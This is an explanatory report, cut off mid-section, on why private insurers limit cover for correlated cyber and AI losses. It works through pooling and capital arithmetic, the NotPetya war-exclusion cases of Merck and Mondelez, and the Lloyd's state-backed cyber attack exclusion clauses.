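# Insuring correlated cyber and AI catastrophes: why private insurers retreat and what state reinsurance can do

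## How insurance works and why correlated losses break it

Cyber insurance pays firms for losses from attacks on their computer systems and, often, from failures of those systems. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, by Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, the first policies against hackers went on sale in 1998, and one of the earliest paid at most $250,000 a year. Insurers have since raised their limits greatly, and firms now want similar cover for mistakes made by the AI systems they use.

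Cyber and AI insurance are both exposed to correlated losses, which strike many policyholders together because they share a cause. Thousands of firms use the same operating systems and rent computers from the same few cloud companies. Many also build their products on the same foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that a handful of developers supply. One fault or attack can therefore cause losses at many firms at once. Insurers have responded with low limits and with exclusions, which are clauses that remove a named kind of loss from cover. Some insurers and researchers have proposed a backstop, which is a state's advance commitment to pay part of the losses above what private insurers bear. The case for a backstop depends on how insurers handle ordinary losses and why the same method fails when losses are correlated.

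### One loss, from the firm to the reinsurer

A firm can avoid a risk, keep it, reduce it, or pay someone else to take it. Insurance is the last of these. The firm pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay for specified losses, so the firm swaps an uncertain cost for a predictable one.

Most of the premium for an everyday risk covers the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Insurers add the cost of selling and running the policies, and a safety loading because claims fluctuate from year to year and the insurer may have misjudged the expected loss (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015, *Insurability of Cyber Risk*). Insurers also hold capital, which is money that investors have put at risk so that the insurer can still pay when a year's claims exceed its premiums. Investors want a return on that money, and policyholders pay for it.

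Suppose a manufacturer with $365m of annual sales takes its orders through a rented cloud service, and the service fails for three days. Lopez and Nkameni (2026) model this kind of loss in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*. They start from a rough rule, published in 2018 by the London insurance market Lloyd's, that a lost day costs 1/365 of annual sales, here $1m. In their model, the firm loses the full daily amount until a backup plan starts, then a smaller daily amount until the service returns. The daily loss then falls in a straight line to zero while the firm catches up. If the manufacturer's backup starts after one day and halves the loss, and catching up takes two days, the firm loses $1m on the first day, $1m over the next two and $0.5m while catching up, for a total of $2.5m.

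The manufacturer's policy has a retention of $250,000, the part of the loss the firm bears before the insurer pays anything. It also has a limit of $2m, the most the insurer will pay. So the insurer pays $2m, and the firm bears the first $250,000 and the $250,000 left over once the limit is reached. The insurer has bought its own insurance, known as reinsurance, which pays the part of any single claim above $500,000, up to $1.5m. The manufacturer therefore bears $0.5m, the insurer $0.5m and the reinsurer $1.5m.

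The retention spares the insurer small claims and gives the firm a reason to keep its backup plan working. The limit caps the insurer's loss on any one policy. The reinsurer takes on slices of risk from many insurers in many countries and relies on them not all claiming for the same event at once.

A cloud failure can upset that calculation. If 300 of the insurer's clients used the same service and each claimed $2m, the insurer would owe $600m from one event. Insurers call such a total their accumulation. The reinsurer would owe its share of all 300 claims, as well as of claims from every other insurer it covers whose clients used that service. The Geneva Association (2023), whose members are insurance chief executives, reported that the prospect of a severe attack makes reinsurers less willing to take on cyber risk, because one incident could trigger claims in several lines of business at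 once.

### The arithmetic of pooling

Insurers can promise far more coverage than they hold in money because most policyholders have no loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the average claim per policy tends to be closer to its expected value as the pool grows. Statisticians call this the law of large numbers.

To see what correlation does to it, take n equal policies. Each produces a claim of one unit with probability p in a year, and r is the correlation between any two of them. A single policy has variance p(1 − p), and any two policies have covariance rp(1 − p). Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances gives the variance of total claims:

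np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

When r is zero, the bracket equals 1. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, then grows with the square root of n, while expected claims grow with n, so the uncertainty shrinks relative to the premiums. When r is above zero, the bracket also grows with n, and in a large pool correlation accounts for most of the variance.

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1m loss, expects $100m in claims a year, whatever the correlation between losses. If losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10m, so a few tens of millions of dollars in capital can get the insurer through almost any year. If the correlation between any two policies' losses is 0.01, the standard deviation is about $100m. A correlation of 0.01 means only that when one firm has a loss, the chance that another given firm has one in the same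 year goes from 1% to just under 2%.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation as a share of expected claims, independent losses | The same, with r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1m | 99.5% | 140.4% |
| 10,000 | $100m | 9.9% | 100.0% |
| 1,000,000 | $10bn | 1.0% | 99.5% |

Insurers usually reduce uncertainty by selling more policies, but this stops working in the last column. However many policies the insurer sells, the ratio never falls below the square root of r(1 − p)/p, which is 99.5% here. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) models the same effect directly by adding an accumulation episode whose cost scales with the size of the portfolio, so new policies add to the catastrophe loss.

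There is little evidence on how strongly cyber losses correlate in practice, so concern about correlation rests more on how firms build and share their systems than on a long record of claims. Biener and colleagues studied 994 cyber incidents from a database of publicly reported losses between 1971 and 2009. They found that 16.8% were connected to a loss at another firm and concluded that most incidents in the sample were not correlated. But even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the standard deviation tenfold in a pool of 10,000, compared with independent losses. The data also stop before most firms had moved their systems to the cloud. Lopez and Nkameni acknowledge that few accumulation events have happened so far, naming two worldwide attacks of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, as the exceptions.

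### What a rare shared failure costs to insure

The standard deviation of a pool's losses is a poor guide to its risk of ruin, because a pool that has a mediocre year every few years can have the same standard deviation as one that has a disastrous year once a century. Cloud and AI risk resembles the second pool.

Suppose the 10,000 policies still have independent ordinary losses, but a fifth of the policyholders depend on the same cloud service or foundation model. That service or model has a 1% chance each year of failing badly enough to cost each of those 2,000 firms $1m. The failure would cost $2bn in total, so it adds $20m a year to expected losses, or $2,000 per policy.

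An extra $20m a year in premiums would take a century to add up to $2bn, and the failure may come in the second year. The insurer therefore needs about $2bn of capital from the start. If investors want a 10% annual return for putting that capital at risk, it costs the insurer $200m a year, ten times the expected annual loss of $20m.

| Per policy | Expected loss | Capital the whole pool needs | Yearly cost of that capital |
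|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent losses | $10,000 | about $26m | about $260 |
| The shared failure | $2,000 | about $2bn | $20,000 |

The first row assumes an insurer that wants to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard in European Union law. Before expenses, the premium is about $10,300 without the shared failure and about $32,300 with it. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about electricity networks, where similar expected losses can require very different amounts of capital because the extreme losses differ.

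The $2bn figure assumes an insurer that sells no other cover. A company that also sells fire and motor policies can hold the same capital against several risks, as long as they do not strike together, which lowers the cost. If this halved the cost of capital in the example, insuring the shared failure would still cost six times its expected loss.

Few buyers would pay that. Economists often describe a cautious buyer with logarithmic utility, under which each halving of wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, a firm worth $2m with a 0.2% yearly chance of losing $1m in the shared failure would pay at most about $2,770 to insure against it. A firm worth $1.1m, which the loss would nearly wipe out, would pay about $5,260. Both amounts are far below the $22,000 the insurer needs. Charging only the 2,000 firms that use the failing service does not help, because the price and expected loss per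 firm both rise fivefold. No price is acceptable to both sides, even though neither has misjudged the risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) similarly finds that when many insured firms depend on one AI model, a premium that covered the maximum correlated loss from its failure would be more than buyers would plausibly pay.

Surveys of demand do not establish the most that buyers would pay for cover. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that more than two thirds of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers would pay at least 10% on top of their current insurance costs for cover against generative AI risks. The highest answer option was the open-ended "more than 20%", and the paper itself calls the result surprisingly high.

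The insurer has cheaper options. If it cuts the limit on shared failures from $1m to $100,000, the event costs it $200m instead of $2bn, and the price of that part of the cover drops from $22,000 to $2,200. The firms then bear nine tenths of the loss. If it excludes shared failures altogether, the premium goes back to about $10,300. This arithmetic alone can lead an insurer to low limits and exclusions, even if it has no particular aversion to cyber risk.

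Lopez and Nkameni distinguish a standard regime, in which isolated claims arrive, from a stressed regime, in which one cloud provider fails and all its users claim together. They advise insurers to balance their policyholders across providers, much as a property insurer avoids filling its books with houses on one coast. This can reduce the capital an insurer needs. Suppose five providers each serve a fifth of the 10,000 firms, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year. An insurer that wants to survive all but one year in 200 must be able to cover one failure, which would cost it $2bn. With twenty equal providers, it must be able to cover two failures in the same year, but each would cost $500m, so $1bn is enough.

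But the AI market limits how widely an insurer can spread its policies across providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the three largest foundation-model providers' share of deployments at over 80%. An insurer of AI users that refused to concentrate its policies on those three would have few customers.

### Independent losses, shared vulnerabilities and contagion

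Not every cyber loss behaves like the cloud failure. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) sorts cyber risks by how losses at different firms are connected.

Some losses are independent of each other. When an employee at one company deletes the wrong database, no other company is harmed. Awiszus and colleagues call these risks idiosyncratic. Ordinary insurance mathematics applies to them. Claims arrive at some rate, and a claim at one firm does not change the rate at other firms.

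Firms that use the same thing, such as a piece of software or a server, share its vulnerabilities. The paper calls these vulnerabilities systematic and models them by making the rate of claims itself random and tying it to a common factor. When someone discovers a flaw in widely used software, for example, the rate jumps at every firm that runs it.

In contagion, which they call systemic, the losses spread from one firm to the next. WannaCry and NotPetya are their examples, both of them malicious programs that travelled through connected networks. Here each incident makes further incidents more likely, and the rate of claims at time t becomes

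λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ φ(t − Tₙ)

where μ is the background rate, the Tₙ are the times of past incidents, and φ is the push that each past incident gives to the present rate, depending on how long ago it happened. (Other writers, Lopez and Nkameni among them, use "systemic" for any event that hits a large part of a portfolio, so the plain names are safer.)

To work out its accumulation from a shared vulnerability, an insurer can in principle ask all its clients which cloud service and AI model they use, and count how many rely on each. With contagion, who is hit depends on who is connected to whom, and *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* warns that trying to get a clear map of those links may be hopeless. Majuca and colleagues had already seen this difficulty in the worms of the early 2000s. They wrote that insurers could try spreading their clients over different hardware and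 software, but that it was an open question whether anyone can partition risk on the internet at all.

A bad update to a foundation model is a shared vulnerability because it reaches every customer directly from the provider. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that private insurers can pool the failures of single AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) if the claims are bounded and records show what the agent did. It proposes a separate public or pooled layer for shocks from model updates. Failures can also spread between AI systems, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to model failures that emerge from many agents interacting.

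### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurance economists often judge whether a risk is insurable by a list of criteria from Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Biener and colleagues applied these criteria to cyber risk. The first two columns of the table below follow their summary, and the third shows how correlation affects each criterion.

| Criterion | What it requires | Effect of correlated losses |
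|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss occurrence | Independent, predictable losses | Direct strain: claims arrive together |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst event that the insurer can survive | Strain: limits cap each claim but not the number of claims |
| Average loss per event | Moderate size | Little, if each firm's loss counts separately |
| Loss exposure | Many loss events a year | Some strain: a shared failure is one rare event, however many claims follow |
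| Information asymmetry | No excessive moral hazard or adverse selection | Mostly a separate problem |
| Insurance premium | A price that covers the insurer's costs and that buyers can afford | Strain: the cost of capital |
| Cover limits | Limits that buyers find acceptable | Strain: insurers lower them |
| Public policy | Consistency with society's values | None |
| Legal restrictions | Law that allows the cover | None |

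Biener and colleagues identified randomness, information asymmetry and cover limits as the main difficulties in insuring cyber risk. They did not think the maximum possible loss was a problem, because past cyber losses had been smaller than other operational losses and because insurers protect themselves with limits. That judgement holds for a single policy, but in the example of the shared failure the insurer owes $2bn even though no claim exceeds $1m. Jia and colleagues later applied the same list to generative AI and did count large losses as a problem.

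### Moral hazard, adverse selection and charity hazard

The information problems in the fifth row would exist even if every loss were independent. There are two, and a third arises once the state might cover losses.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. For instance, a firm with generous cyber cover may put off testing its backups. Insurers usually respond with retentions, along with inspections and discounts for good security. Researchers disagree about whether cyber cover lowers or raises firms' security spending overall. Shared systems further weaken a firm's incentive to take care. Biener and colleagues point out that a careful firm remains exposed through careless ones, so part of the benefit of its spending goes to others.

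Adverse selection is the tendency of those at highest risk to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer customers. A company that knows its systems are old and unpatched asks for the largest policy on offer, at a price meant for average firms. In 2015 Biener and colleagues found no empirical support for this in cyber insurance, though they thought the threat was strong in theory. In a survey by Jia and colleagues, firms that had suffered severe generative AI failures showed more demand for cover, which hints at adverse selection in AI insurance.

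Charity hazard means insuring or preparing too little because one expects a government rescue. After the 2002 floods, European governments gave their citizens billions of euros in aid. Raschky and Weck-Hannemann (2007), in *Charity hazard*, asked why so much of the damage had been uninsured. One explanation is that people had counted on the aid. The evidence is mixed, but Andor, Osberghaus and Simora (2017), in *Natural disasters and governmental aid*, surveyed German homeowners and found a substantial charity hazard in the insurance decisions of those in flood-prone areas.

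## NotPetya and the lawsuits over the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017, malware later called NotPetya began disabling computers at companies around the world. It cost businesses an estimated $10bn and insurers about $3bn. Most of the insurers' losses were on property policies. Several insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia had launched the attack and that their policies excluded hostile acts by states. When the drug company Merck and the snack company Mondelez sued, no court had decided whether a traditional war exclusion applies to malware.

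### From Ukrainian accounting software to 64 countries

The attack began with M.E.Doc, a program that companies in Ukraine use to send invoices and tax data to the government. The New Jersey Appellate Division reproduced Merck's account of the attack in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Some time before mid-April 2017, intruders got into the systems of the Ukrainian firm behind M.E.Doc, including its update system. They hid back doors in the updates, which gave them access to the network of each customer that installed one. Merck had a server in Ukraine that checked for new versions automatically.

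NotPetya encrypted a machine's data, made the machine unusable and displayed a ransom demand. It infected about 10,000 Merck computers within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in total, disrupting the company's factories, research and sales. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the largest oil producer. The M.E.Doc updates were a shared vulnerability, and from there the malware spread by contagion. If an insurer had asked Merck to list its most important software suppliers, Merck probably would not have named M.E.Doc.

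On 15 February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and the White House did the same hours later (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). The UK Foreign Office said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and blamed the wider damage on the malware's indiscriminate design (*Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*). The White House described the attack as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. Russia's embassy in London replied that Britain had no evidence (TASS, *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia*, 2018). In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers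 Charged*).

### What it cost, and why property insurers paid

The usual figures for NotPetya's cost come from PCS, a unit of the data company Verisk that estimates insurers' catastrophe losses. *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* (Verisk, 2019) put the total at $10bn and the insured part at more than $3bn. The total is rough. American prosecutors put the combined losses of three victims, one of them a large American drug maker, at nearly $1bn, which is less than Merck alone claimed. Verisk's list puts the losses from two email worms, Sobig in 2003 and Mydoom in 2004, at $37bn and $38bn, although the White House called NotPetya the costliest cyber attack in history.

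Of the dozen large cyber events on Verisk's list, only NotPetya and WannaCry caused insurers meaningful direct losses, and WannaCry cost them just $50m to $60m. About 85% of the insured loss from NotPetya came from property policies that insurers had not sold as cyber cover. In *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*, Artemis reported a similar split based on PCS figures, with about 90% of a total insured loss of just under $3.3bn coming from silent cover. Cover is silent when a policy pays for a cyber loss that it neither mentions nor excludes.

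Merck claimed for its NotPetya losses on its property insurance as well as its affirmative cyber cover, which expressly names the cyber loss it pays for. According to Artemis, the affirmative cover paid $250m. But cyber policies had low limits, while Merck's property policies had limits of $1.75bn in total, above a retention of $150m. These were "all risks" policies, under which the insurer pays for any physical loss or damage that the policy does not exclude. Bateman (2020), in *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance*, points out that a firm with a very large cyber loss has every reason to claim on its property policies, because they pay so much more. The property insurers may have collected no premium for the cyber risk.

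The word "silent" does not quite fit Merck's policies, which defined physical loss to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data, coding, program or software". They also covered business interruption when a malicious act against Merck stopped its computers from working. Merck's lawyers at Covington (2023) describe them as policies that expressly cover cyber losses. Although the insurers had agreed in writing to pay for damaged data, they seem not to have worked out how large such a loss could be, or that it could hit many of their clients in one afternoon.

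The insured loss was also highly concentrated. By Artemis's figures, four policyholders produced about nine tenths of it, with Merck accounting for about $2bn and the other three for about $1bn combined. Verisk said that without the two largest claims, the event would have cost insurers about as much as a bad hailstorm in a single American state. The Merck figure may be too high, because it includes $1.75bn of silent cover, the full limit of the property programme. On a loss of about $1.4bn, the property insurers would owe about $1.25bn after the retention.

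NotPetya is weaker evidence of accumulation than its reputation suggests. Hundreds of organisations had losses at once, but about $7bn of those losses were uninsured, and insurers mostly paid a few huge claims. Insurers still had reason to worry about the next event. Bateman cites an industry model of a global malware attack that could cost up to $193bn, and insurers would bear a larger share if more firms had cover by then.

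### Merck v. ACE

Merck notified its property insurers in July 2017. They replied that they reserved their rights, meaning that they might refuse the claim. In March 2018, a few weeks after the British and American statements about Russia, most of them sent a second letter that raised the war exclusion for the first time. Merck sued on 2 August 2018 over 26 policies, and later that month most of the insurers formally denied the claim. They relied on a consultant, Kroll, which had concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely behind the attack, though Merck disputed this.

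The exclusion removed cover for harm resulting from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or sovereign power, by military, naval or air forces, or by an agent of any of these. Insurers at Lloyd's began excluding war from marine policies in the eighteenth century. Experts on both sides agreed that the phrase "hostile or warlike action", or something close to it, dates from the 1950s.

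The insurers conceded that NotPetya might not be "warlike" and relied instead on the word "hostile". They argued that the exclusion covered any government action that was hostile in the broadest dictionary sense, meaning unfriendly or showing a desire to harm. At the appeal hearing, reported by Liberatore (2023) in *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*, a lawyer for one insurer called Merck's loss collateral damage from a Russian attack on Ukraine and said a clause covering "time of peace or war" was meant for exactly that. A trade association of insurers added that a general exclusion cannot list every event it applies to, and that courts would unsettle the whole market if they refused to enforce such clauses whenever a new kind of event occurred. Merck's lawyer answered that war means armed force, that dictionaries define "cyberwar" separately, and that even if some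 cyber attacks amount to war, putting malware in accounting software does not.

Merck won in the trial court and on appeal. In December 2021 the trial judge, Thomas Walsh, ruled without a trial that the war exclusion did not apply. He observed that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything remotely similar. Both sides knew that cyber attacks, some of them by states, had become common, yet the insurers "did nothing to change the language of the exemption". Merck could therefore expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare.

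On 1 May 2023 the three appeal judges agreed. Under New Jersey law a policyholder must first show that its loss falls within the cover. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. On that basis the judges held that the clause required some kind of military action, not just a government's ill will. Applying it to NotPetya would have meant stretching "hostile" to its outer limit. The rest of the clause supports their reading, since it mentions combating an attack and names armed forces. The insurers' reading would also exclude damage done by a customs officer out of spite.

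The judges then reviewed a century of cases on similar clauses. Courts had applied them to the sinking of the Lusitania, to American soldiers' deaths in Korea and to veterans' claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide whose only foreseeable use was in the Vietnam War. They had refused to apply them to an airliner that hijackers blew up or to a Beirut hotel damaged in factional fighting. The judges concluded that no court had applied such an exclusion without a clear war or concerted military action.

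The New Jersey Appellate Division did not decide who had launched NotPetya, because it held that the exclusion did not apply whether the attacker was a state or a private group. It also declined the insurers' request to say which cyber attacks the exclusion might cover, so an attack that opened the way for an invading army could still fall within it.

By then most of the insurers had settled. The remaining eight disputed just under $700m, about 40% of the cover. The state's supreme court agreed in July 2023 to hear their case and set argument for 4 January 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). On 3 January the insurers told the court they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential.

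### Mondelez v. Zurich

Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya and put its losses at more than $100m. Ferland's *Cyber Insurance* describes Mondelez's complaint against Zurich, its property insurer. The policy covered damage to data and software, specifically including damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". It also excluded hostile or warlike action, in nearly the same words as Merck's policy.

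Zurich denied Mondelez's claim on 1 June 2018, withdrew the denial on 18 July, and denied the claim again on 9 October (Masters 2022, *Insurance in Times of War*). Mondelez said that between the two denials Zurich had promised it a $10m advance and had not paid it. Mondelez sued in Illinois the day after the second denial, arguing that insurers had never applied such a war exclusion to anything except conventional armed conflict.

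The case went to a jury in October 2022 with a second question, whether the malware attacks counted as one event or two. Mondelez said the malware had struck on 22 and 27 June, knocking out a different set of servers each time. If those were separate events, the policy limit could apply to each, increasing the most Zurich might owe. The jury never answered either question. The companies announced a settlement on 27 October, the day the two-week trial was due to end, as Wood reported in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (2022). They did not disclose its terms.

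### Bystanders to a state's attack

War exclusions have never exempted bystanders, so one could apply to Merck and Mondelez even though neither company had any part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The passengers on the Lusitania were bystanders, as was the owner of a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a military flare drifted onto it. A federal court applied the exclusion to the milk plant. The insurers could fairly argue that NotPetya had also spread beyond its target, since the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

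The American panel compared NotPetya to a 1922 case in which two merchant ships in a wartime convoy collided through bad navigation. The court held that this was not a war loss, although the ships were in convoy only because of the war. The panel thought NotPetya's link to any military action was similarly weak. But the collision was an accident, whereas NotPetya was a deliberate attack on M.E.Doc's users. The flare is the closer parallel if NotPetya was a military operation in an armed conflict. The panel called it a non-military attack on a software company, outside any armed conflict or military objective. However, the British and American governments had blamed the Russian military, and the White House had connected the attack with the conflict in Ukraine. That was the insurers' best argument, and they should have put it before their argument from dictionary definitions.

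The insurers' argument still had weak points. The targets were largely civilian, and one of the appeal judges asked how the attack could be warlike when more than 80% of Merck's losses occurred in the United States. Bateman quotes an earlier American ruling that attacks on civilians of neutral countries, far from any fighting, are not "warlike operations". The most serious weakness was that the insurers had promised in the same policies to pay for damaged data. Ferland argues in the Mondelez case that a broad reading of the exclusion would take away cover for the very kind of event the parties had agreed to insure. The New Jersey result looks right as a reading of these contracts.

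Insurers have a better case on the separate question of whether they should exclude such attacks. They exclude war because it causes correlated losses that nobody can price, and a state with a skilled hacking unit can cause the same kind of loss. Cover might also make governments a little more willing to launch such attacks, if insurance payments reduce the harm when the attacks also hit their own countries' firms.

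Even so, a clause that depends on who the attacker was is a poor way to limit accumulation. If a criminal gang had released NotPetya, the insurers would have owed just as much and had no exclusion to invoke. When a state breaks into one company, the loss may be large, but it is not correlated with other losses, so an insurer can pool it as it would a fire. Insurers had usually paid for high-profile attacks of this kind, such as North Korea's on Sony Pictures in 2014, but the broad reading of "hostile" would have excluded nearly all of them.

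The attacker's identity is also hard to prove. An insurer must show who carried out the attack and that they acted for a state. Many states use loosely controlled hackers so that they can deny involvement. In a civil case the insurer only has to show that its account is more likely than not, but the best evidence is usually secret. Governments may also choose their words with insurance in mind. According to Bateman, President Obama called the Sony attack "cybervandalism" partly to avoid harming Sony's insurance claims.

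### What the cases left behind

Only the New Jersey ruling has force as precedent, since the Mondelez case produced no ruling on the exclusion. On 23 January 2024, the Supreme Court of New Jersey dismissed the appeals in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* because the parties had agreed to end them, so the appeals court's decision stands. The appeals court had approved that decision for publication, which makes it binding on the state's trial courts. Courts elsewhere may follow it but do not have to.

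The question may not come up again in the same form. Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation*, by a lawyer who had joined a brief supporting Merck's side, notes that many insurers have since made their policies more specific about which cyber attacks they cover, although ambiguities remain. The rulings gave them reason to do so, because the appeal judges cited several cases in which New Jersey courts had enforced exclusions against policyholders, and in each the clause plainly described what had happened. An insurer can expect a court to uphold an exclusion for state cyber attacks if the policy states it clearly.

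Insurers had begun rewriting their policies before the courts ruled. Carrier Management (2020) described them removing cyber losses from property and other lines and covering them in separate cyber policies. This helps insurers estimate what they could owe, but it also removes the high limits that Merck could claim on. Even though Merck won, a company in its position today would probably recover less.

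Bateman had proposed splitting the old clause into two exclusions. One would apply to cyber catastrophes, defined by the scale and nature of the losses, whoever caused them and even if they were accidental. A second, much narrower exclusion would apply to cyber losses in areas of actual fighting. Insurers would then seldom have to prove who was behind an attack, but firms would have no private cover for the largest events, and Bateman thought government backstops might be needed. The Lloyd's market instead drafted exclusions for state-backed attacks, which left the attacker's identity central to disputes over coverage.

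## Lloyd's exclusion of state-backed cyber attacks

Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which many separate insurers, called syndicates, work under one set of rules. Each syndicate puts up its own capital, and a firm called a managing agent runs it and decides which risks to take. The market wrote £34.7bn of premiums in the first half of 2026, according to Lloyd's in *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026). The Lloyd's corporation supervises the market and instructs the syndicates through notices called market bulletins.

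Lloyd's rules on cyber cover also affect policies written by other insurers. A large company usually buys insurance in layers from several insurers. The Australian law firm Allens, in *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), thought it highly likely that Lloyd's syndicates would take upper layers in large programmes, and expected other insurers to adopt similar wording. Some have done so. *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list kept by the Lloyd's Market Association, the managing agents' trade body, assesses wordings from AIG, Chubb, Zurich and AXA XL against the Lloyd's rules. But many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still contain a war clause from before the Second World War, or something close to it, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

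### The instruction on silent cover

In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority told the British insurers it supervises to plan how to reduce silent cover, the source of most of the insured loss from NotPetya. In July, Lloyd's (2019) instructed its syndicates to make every policy either cover cyber losses expressly or exclude them. The requirement applied first to insurance of clients' own property, from 1 January 2020, in classes ranging from nuclear plants and cargo to fine art and livestock. Liability policies and reinsurance treaties were to follow in two phases in 2020 and 2021.

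Lloyd's counted accidents as cyber losses, so an insurer had to say whether its policy covered losses from a botched software update as well as from an attack. If local law prevented an insurer from changing the policy's wording, the managing agent had to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when calculating accumulated exposure.

The instruction made cover clearer but did not reduce it. An insurer could comply by promising generous cyber cover, and Merck's property policies, which named damage to data, might well have met the requirement. The instruction also did not eliminate silent cover. Simmons & Simmons say that the rush to meet the deadlines produced inconsistent wordings, and that insurers outside Lloyd's may still issue policies that don't mention cyber risk.

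In July 2020 Lloyd's required nearly all policies to exclude losses caused by war. For cyber policies, this raised the question of when malware counts as war, which a court was then considering in Merck's case. The Lloyd's Market Association offered four alternative clauses in *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021), a few weeks before the trial judge ruled for Merck. It called the clauses illustrative and left its members free to change them.

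### What Market Bulletin Y5381 requires

Lloyd's restricted that freedom on 16 August 2022 with Market Bulletin Y5381. From 31 March 2023, every standalone cyber policy in the market had to exclude certain state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise (Clifford Chance, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023). Lloyd's presented the requirements to an insurance committee that advises the US Treasury (Lloyd's, 2022).

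If the policy has no separate war exclusion, it must exclude losses from war, declared or not. It must also exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The second requirement is narrower than the bulletin's title, "State backed cyber-attack exclusions", suggests. For example, the insurer may still pay if a foreign intelligence service steals one manufacturer's designs.

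The policy must also make clear whether it excludes losses on computers outside the affected state, and Lloyd's accepts either choice. This may be the most valuable term in the clause for a multinational, because malware aimed at one country can do most of its damage to the company's computers in other countries.

The insurer and policyholder also need what Lloyd's calls a "robust basis" for attribution, or deciding which state, if any, was behind an attack. Lloyd's does not specify whose judgment should count. Finally, the policy must define all its key terms clearly.

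### The model clauses

The association numbered its four clauses LMA 5564 to LMA 5567. The 2021 text of the last one, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, gave most weight to attribution by the government of the country where the affected computer was located. Until that government attributed the attack, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and meanwhile it did not have to pay. If the government took unreasonably long or never reached a view, the insurer could try to prove who was responsible with other evidence. The British and American governments blamed Russia for NotPetya nearly eight months after the attack.

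The same text excluded retaliatory cyber operations between seven named states if at least two of them suffered major harm. The seven were China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. The list did not include Iran, Israel, North Korea or Ukraine.

In January 2023 the association dropped both the list of states and the sentence about withholding payment. It issued each clause in an A version, with a paragraph on attribution, and a B version without one. Under the A versions, the insurer and the policyholder consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include a government's official statement. The insurer must still prove that the exclusion applies. A managing agent that uses a B version must explain to Lloyd's how it expects to deal with attribution.

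The revised clauses are *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), or LMA 5564A, and its companions *No. 2*, *No. 3* and *No. 4*. In the table, a "crippling" attack is one that has a major detrimental impact on a state's security, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service. The clauses call such a state an "impacted state".

| Clause, A and B versions | State attack outside war, not crippling | Crippling attack: computers in the impacted state | Crippling attack: computers elsewhere | State attack as part of a war |
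|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMA 5564 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA 5565 | Covered up to a separate limit | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA 5566 | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| LMA 5567 | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |

LMA 5565 has blanks for the separate limits, and if nobody fills them in, the policy pays nothing for any state attack. The 2023 revision widened the definition of a cyber operation to include copying and removing data, so LMA 5564 now excludes ordinary espionage.

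Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* reported early advice that LMA 5564 would suit many contracts, while LMA 5567 would cause the most hesitation because it was the most complex clause. Yet most of the other clauses on the association's 2025 list follow the LMA 5567 model. The list does not show how many policies use each clause.

### Three attacks under LMA 5567A

The clause excludes cyber operations carried out as part of a war, which it defines as armed conflict involving physical force, declared or not. Suppose the Russian military releases a second NotPetya during fighting with Ukraine, and it spreads to an American drug company. If the insurer proves that the attack was part of the war, the company has no cover for the attack in any country, because the exception for computers outside the impacted state does not apply to wartime operations.

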